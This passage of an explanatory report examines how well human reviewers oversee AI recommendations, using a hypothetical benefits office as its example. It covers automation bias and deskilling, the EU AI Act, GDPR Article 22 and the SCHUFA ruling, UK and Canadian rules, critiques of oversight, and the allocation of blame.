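| Traffic light based on several models | Probably more errors caught | Unclear | Recommendations and drafts |
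| Warning about the AI's error rate | Somewhat more errors caught | Unclear | Recommendations that are easy to check |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Little or no change | Possibly more good advice accepted | Recommendations with reasoning the reviewer can check |
| List of alternative diagnoses | Fewer errors caught | Unclear | Needs redesign before use |
| Shading uncertain words | No improvement | More good advice accepted | Drafts, if the marks prove reliable |
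| Practice with seeded errors | More errors of the practised kind caught | Unclear | Drafts and recommendations |
| Compulsory corrections | Fewer errors caught | Unclear | Best avoided |

How reviewers feel about a change is a poor guide to whether it works. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of the physicians in each group said seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Yet in the group that answered before consulting the AI, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people trusted and liked the AI less in the conditions where they were better at catching its errors. An office that chose between designs by asking its employees could therefore pick a less effective one.

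### When reviewers stop doing the work

de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested forcing and similar methods in single sessions. Over months, employees may learn to click through a prompt that made them stop and think on the first day. They may also lose the skills that a good check requires.

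Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators in industrial control rooms keep their skills by using them and seeing the results, so experienced operators who only monitor a machine gradually lose those skills. The machine handles routine work and leaves people the unusual situations, which demand more skill than the work they used to do. The first operators can still draw on what they learned before automation, but their successors never had that practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

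Recent evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of colonoscopies done without this help. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the clinics introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed to the drop.

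Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
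| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well in the last period as in the first, so they had neither lost skill nor kept the improvement they made with the AI. The Norwegian trial was also large enough to make a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely among its doctors. The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, while the 95% confidence interval for all the Norwegian doctors was 0.82 to 1.11.

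Both studies could be right. They counted different growths, and the Norwegian doctors did only 69 to 312 examinations each with the AI, which may be too few to weaken a habit. The doctors also knew they were in a trial, which may have kept them attentive. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so the results are weak evidence about each of them individually.

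Doctors who use the AI still steer the camera and search the bowel themselves. Employees who approve letters may stop writing altogether, so they could lose more skill than the doctors did. To keep its ten caseworkers in practice, the office could have each of them decide 30 randomly chosen claims a month without seeing the AI's proposal. This would take 50 hours, about 3% of the time a full review takes, and would also supply the unaided decisions needed to measure the catch rate. Nobody has established whether 30 claims a month is enough to maintain the skill, so the office would have to check whether the caseworkers' unaided accuracy falls.

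## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Keeping caseworkers able to check the AI's output well takes the benefits office time, but in the European Union some of this work will soon be a legal duty. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI according to the harm it could do and requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems. It divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. If the office buys its claims system from a software company, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

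### What the AI Act requires

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the wording as of July 2026, lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
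- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

The requirement on automation bias is modest. A warning in the manual might make caseworkers aware of the tendency, but awareness does not guarantee that they will resist it. The students who classified tissue samples knew roughly how often the AI was wrong and still followed its wrong advice. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could claim to comply even if reviewers miss 70% of the system's errors, and an authority could reply that nobody can effectively oversee such a system.

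The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. Separate checks stop one reviewer from deferring to the other, but both may still misjudge the same difficult faces.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the office's own duties. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides would have lacked that authority. The office must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell claimants that it uses the system in their cases. If it controls the input data, it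 must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system puts people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

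One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. By October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk AI was available, on quality management, according to an update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Providers therefore still have no official standard for how to make oversight effective in practice.

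Organisations may need the extra time. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations. Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Which of the office's systems are high-risk

Having a human make the decision does not take a system out of the high-risk category. High-risk examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include a system that recommends to a caseworker whether someone should receive unemployment benefit, and one that flags applications for possible fraud, since a flag can delay or suspend a claim. The office's scored recommendations would clearly be high-risk too, but software that only works out which employee should handle a claim would not.

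Some tools are exempt from the high-risk requirements because the Commission expects a human to check their output. Software that only summarises medical reports for a benefits decision is exempt if the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Software that summarises a conversation with a claimant is exempt if the caseworker took part in the conversation and can check the summary.

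The exemption for conversations fits the evidence from the Norwegian newsroom, where reporters checked summaries of stories they had written themselves. The exemption for medical reports is harder to defend. It depends on the caseworker checking the summary against the reports, but a summary saves her little time if she still has to go through them, so she has a reason to stop opening them.

The Commission gives no example of a letter announcing a decision a caseworker has already made. Writing such a letter does not involve evaluating anyone's eligibility, so the office's drafting tool is probably not high-risk unless the AI also chooses the outcome. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

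### When a scored recommendation is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), another EU law, already applies to all three arrangements. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing housing support has a legal effect. A solely automated decision with such effects is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

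The rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing may apply to the office even though a caseworker decides every claim. In December 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted the rule broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and supplied the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have been stuck, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, had not formally made the decision.

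The ruling does not exactly fit the benefits office, which both runs the AI and decides the claims. It would fit better if the office bought scores from a supplier and almost always followed them. In either case, the question is how much the caseworker contributes to the decision.

The judgment gives no percentage above which a recommendation becomes the decision, and the agreement rate alone would be a poor test. With the office's first AI, caseworkers accept 93.4% of 10,000 proposals, yet they correct 60% of the errors. Comparing their decisions with those they make without seeing the proposal is more informative. The Wisconsin algorithm looks like advice, since judges agreed with it only slightly more often when they saw its recommendation. The Polish one, which advisers almost never overrode, looks much more like an automated decision.

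Article 22 also restricts the selective review described earlier. If caseworkers check only the 3,000 claims with lower scores, the office makes about 451 wrong decisions a month instead of 504, but no human decides the other 7,000 claims. The office would need a law that authorises those decisions. Asking claimants to agree to them is unlikely to be an alternative, because someone who needs help with the rent is hardly free to refuse consent. The rule serves to give people someone to argue with as well as to improve accuracy, but an office that follows it may have to accept more errors.

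### Whether a quick approval is meaningful

Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities rule out token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The office would not meet this standard by having caseworkers click through those 7,000 claims at five seconds each, because a file takes ten minutes to read.

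The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there was no *meaningful human involvement* in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Decisions that fail the test are restricted less than in the EU. Organisations may generally make significant decisions solely by machine if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

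The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. For the benefits office, reviewers' results on seeded errors would be more convincing evidence of that assessment than their approval times.

Whether a human has made the decision in a draft letter depends largely on what happened before it was written. An employee who approves a refusal letter in ten seconds is checking it badly, but a human has still made the decision if a caseworker had already properly considered and refused the claim. If the AI chose to refuse and wrote the letter, those ten seconds are the only human involvement. None of these rules sets a minimum time, and a simple claim may need only a minute.

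Part of this argument does not arise in Canada, because its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A department rates the impact of its system from level I to level IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.

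The Canadian approach is based on how a mistake would affect the claimant, so a department cannot avoid the directive by adding someone to approve the output. It would also let the office automate minor decisions openly. But for serious decisions, like the European rules, it leaves open whether the human who made the final decision did more than sign it.

### When an answer is only information

If a claimant asks the chatbot whether savings count against housing support and it explains the limit, it has given her information rather than a decision, because she can still apply and a caseworker will decide. This is true even if the answer is wrong, although the office could be liable for the error, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's.

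Suppose instead the chatbot asks how much she has saved, tells her she does not qualify and closes her application. The chatbot has then refused her application without any employee taking part. Adding a grader does not change this, because the grader is also automated.

It is harder to classify a chatbot that tells a claimant she does not qualify but leaves the application form open. She has formally lost nothing, but if most people who get this answer never apply, it has much the same effect as a refusal. A court could extend the reasoning in SCHUFA, where the judges looked at what a score led to in practice. But in that case the score influenced a lender with power over the applicant, whereas here the claimant decides for herself whether to rely on the answer. The office could reduce both the legal doubt and the harm by adding a button that sends the question to a caseworker.

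The European Commission's examples of chatbots for caseworkers distinguish assessments from facts. A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular person's application is high-risk, while one that only looks up facts such as the applicant's age is exempt. By the same logic, a public chatbot that works out whether a particular person qualifies is probably high-risk, but one that only explains the savings limit probably isn't. For ordinary chatbots, the Act doesn't require an employee to read the answers. It mainly requires that people know they are dealing with an AI, a rule that has applied since August 2026.

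### Ben Green's objection

All these rules assume that human oversight helps. The researcher Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they widely rely on human oversight, although the evidence suggests that people are often bad at it. Green argues that such rules make matters worse by making flawed systems seem legitimate. An agency can defend an inaccurate algorithm by pointing to the employee who supervises it, and the public trusts a safeguard that provides little protection.

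*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses this criticism and raises much the same irony as Bainbridge did, that the people an AI is meant to outperform have to supervise it. The legal researcher Johann Laux said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI more when they hear that a human is involved, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

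Green proposes instead moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it. The public would also have a say in whether the agency uses it.

Oversight sometimes works. The law students caught more than half of their assistant's errors, and Sterz and colleagues cite other cases in which operators spotted a machine's mistakes. They also describe a method, *conformal prediction*, that gives the human a more manageable job. The AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system uses the answer if there is only one, and a human chooses if there are several. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. For the benefits office, though, every claim for which the set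 held one answer would be a solely automated decision, with the legal difficulty that brings.

Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it requires oversight in addition to a good system, not as a substitute for one. Article 14 requires oversight in particular for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy. This answers Green's objection for high-risk systems, at least on paper. It does not answer the objection to Article 22 of the GDPR or to the exemption for summaries, because in those cases human involvement exempts the system from stricter rules. An organisation then has a reason to appoint a reviewer even if the reviewer achieves nothing.

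Both replies are compatible with Green's demand for evidence. The office could test its reviewers before introducing a system and keep them once it is in use, so that a claimant still has somebody who can listen and change the result.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues try to define what a reviewer needs in order to reduce risk. They name four conditions, and oversight is effective only if the reviewer meets them all. Cases from earlier sections illustrate how each can fail:

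| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the output or its effects | Managers forbid overrides, as some did in Poland |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the remedy | The document that would expose the error is missing |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action, carry it out and stay attentive | After forty correct proposals, the caseworker's mind wanders |
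| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Targets reward the number of notices sent, as in Robodebt |

The first condition requires the reviewer's power to be real. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does not work, or an override that the organisation ignores by default, a pseudo-option. For epistemic access, the reviewer needs only enough knowledge to notice the risk and know what to do about it.

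The AI Act covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well, since it gives reviewers the right to override the system and requires that they understand it. It addresses self-control through reviewers' awareness of automation bias and the employer's duty to support them. It has no explicit rule on intentions, so an office could give caseworkers training and a working override button while paying them a bonus for every claim they close.

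The conditions help explain why oversight fails, but an office cannot tell from a checklist whether its caseworkers know enough. Laux gives the example of an employer who hands the reviewer two sheets of paper on errors and bias and then records that the reviewer has had proper instructions. To find out whether the instructions work, the employer would have to test the reviewer afterwards. Laux accepts that testing is slower and more expensive than a checklist.

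The extra work looks manageable for the benefits office. Reviewing 500 seeded errors at ten minutes each would take caseworkers about 83 hours, or 5% of one month's review time, and would let the office estimate the share of errors they catch to within about four percentage points. Preparing realistic errors would take additional time.

### Who takes the blame

According to Sterz and colleagues, somebody with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A caseworker who had no way to recognise an error should therefore not be blamed for approving it, though she may be blamed anyway because her name is on the decision.

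The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in an automated system the human takes the blame and protects the technology. Laux gives the example of two Boeing crashes, for which people first blamed the pilots before it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose of the plane down. A front-line public service worker could similarly be blamed for errors that a faulty design made hard to see.

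Doctors have begun to object to this role. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid lump and judges it harmless, while an AI flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she must document and justify her decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI is right. Toro-Tobon argues that clinician oversight is shifting responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and attention.

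Uneven blame can also lower the catch rate. Suppose a caseworker wants to minimise the blame she can expect. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *B* the blame for overriding a correct proposal and *b* the blame for accepting a wrong one. Overriding exposes her to (1 − *p*)*B* and accepting to *pb*, so she will override only if:

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *b*)

A caseworker who cares only about avoiding blame, and who would be blamed equally for wrongly accepting the AI's recommendation and wrongly overriding it, overrides when she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings nine times as much blame, she has to be 90% sure the AI is wrong before she overrides it. Real caseworkers also care about the claimant, but an employer that investigates only overrides pushes them towards accepting the AI's recommendations.

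### Moving duties to those who see the pattern

As the heart-sound trial showed, individual reviewers can correct errors without noticing that the system has failed. If a fault made the office's AI wrongly refuse 20 self-employed people a month, each of the ten caseworkers would see only about two of them. The office could look at all 20 together and see what they have in common, and a supplier with many customers could see it sooner.

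Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a reviewer corrects single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or other specialists look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, somebody makes sure the organisation follows the law and its contracts. A caseworker could contribute to systemic oversight by reporting odd refusals, but someone else would be responsible for finding the common cause.

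Article 26 of the AI Act already moves some duties in this direction by obliging the organisation to monitor the system and report risks to the provider. Dennstädt and colleagues conclude that hospitals can no longer just buy a system and must work with the supplier for as long as they use it. Their plan includes testing the AI on site and assessing its effects on fundamental rights. The SCHUFA judgment similarly places duties on the company that knows how the score works.

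Only some of the responsibility can shift away from the caseworker. A supplier may never see the claimant's file, and it has a commercial reason to blame failures on the people using its product. A single refusal based on a misread payslip would also not show up in aggregate figures. It could still be fair to hold the caseworker responsible for that error if the payslip was in the file and she had the time to read it and the authority to change the decision.
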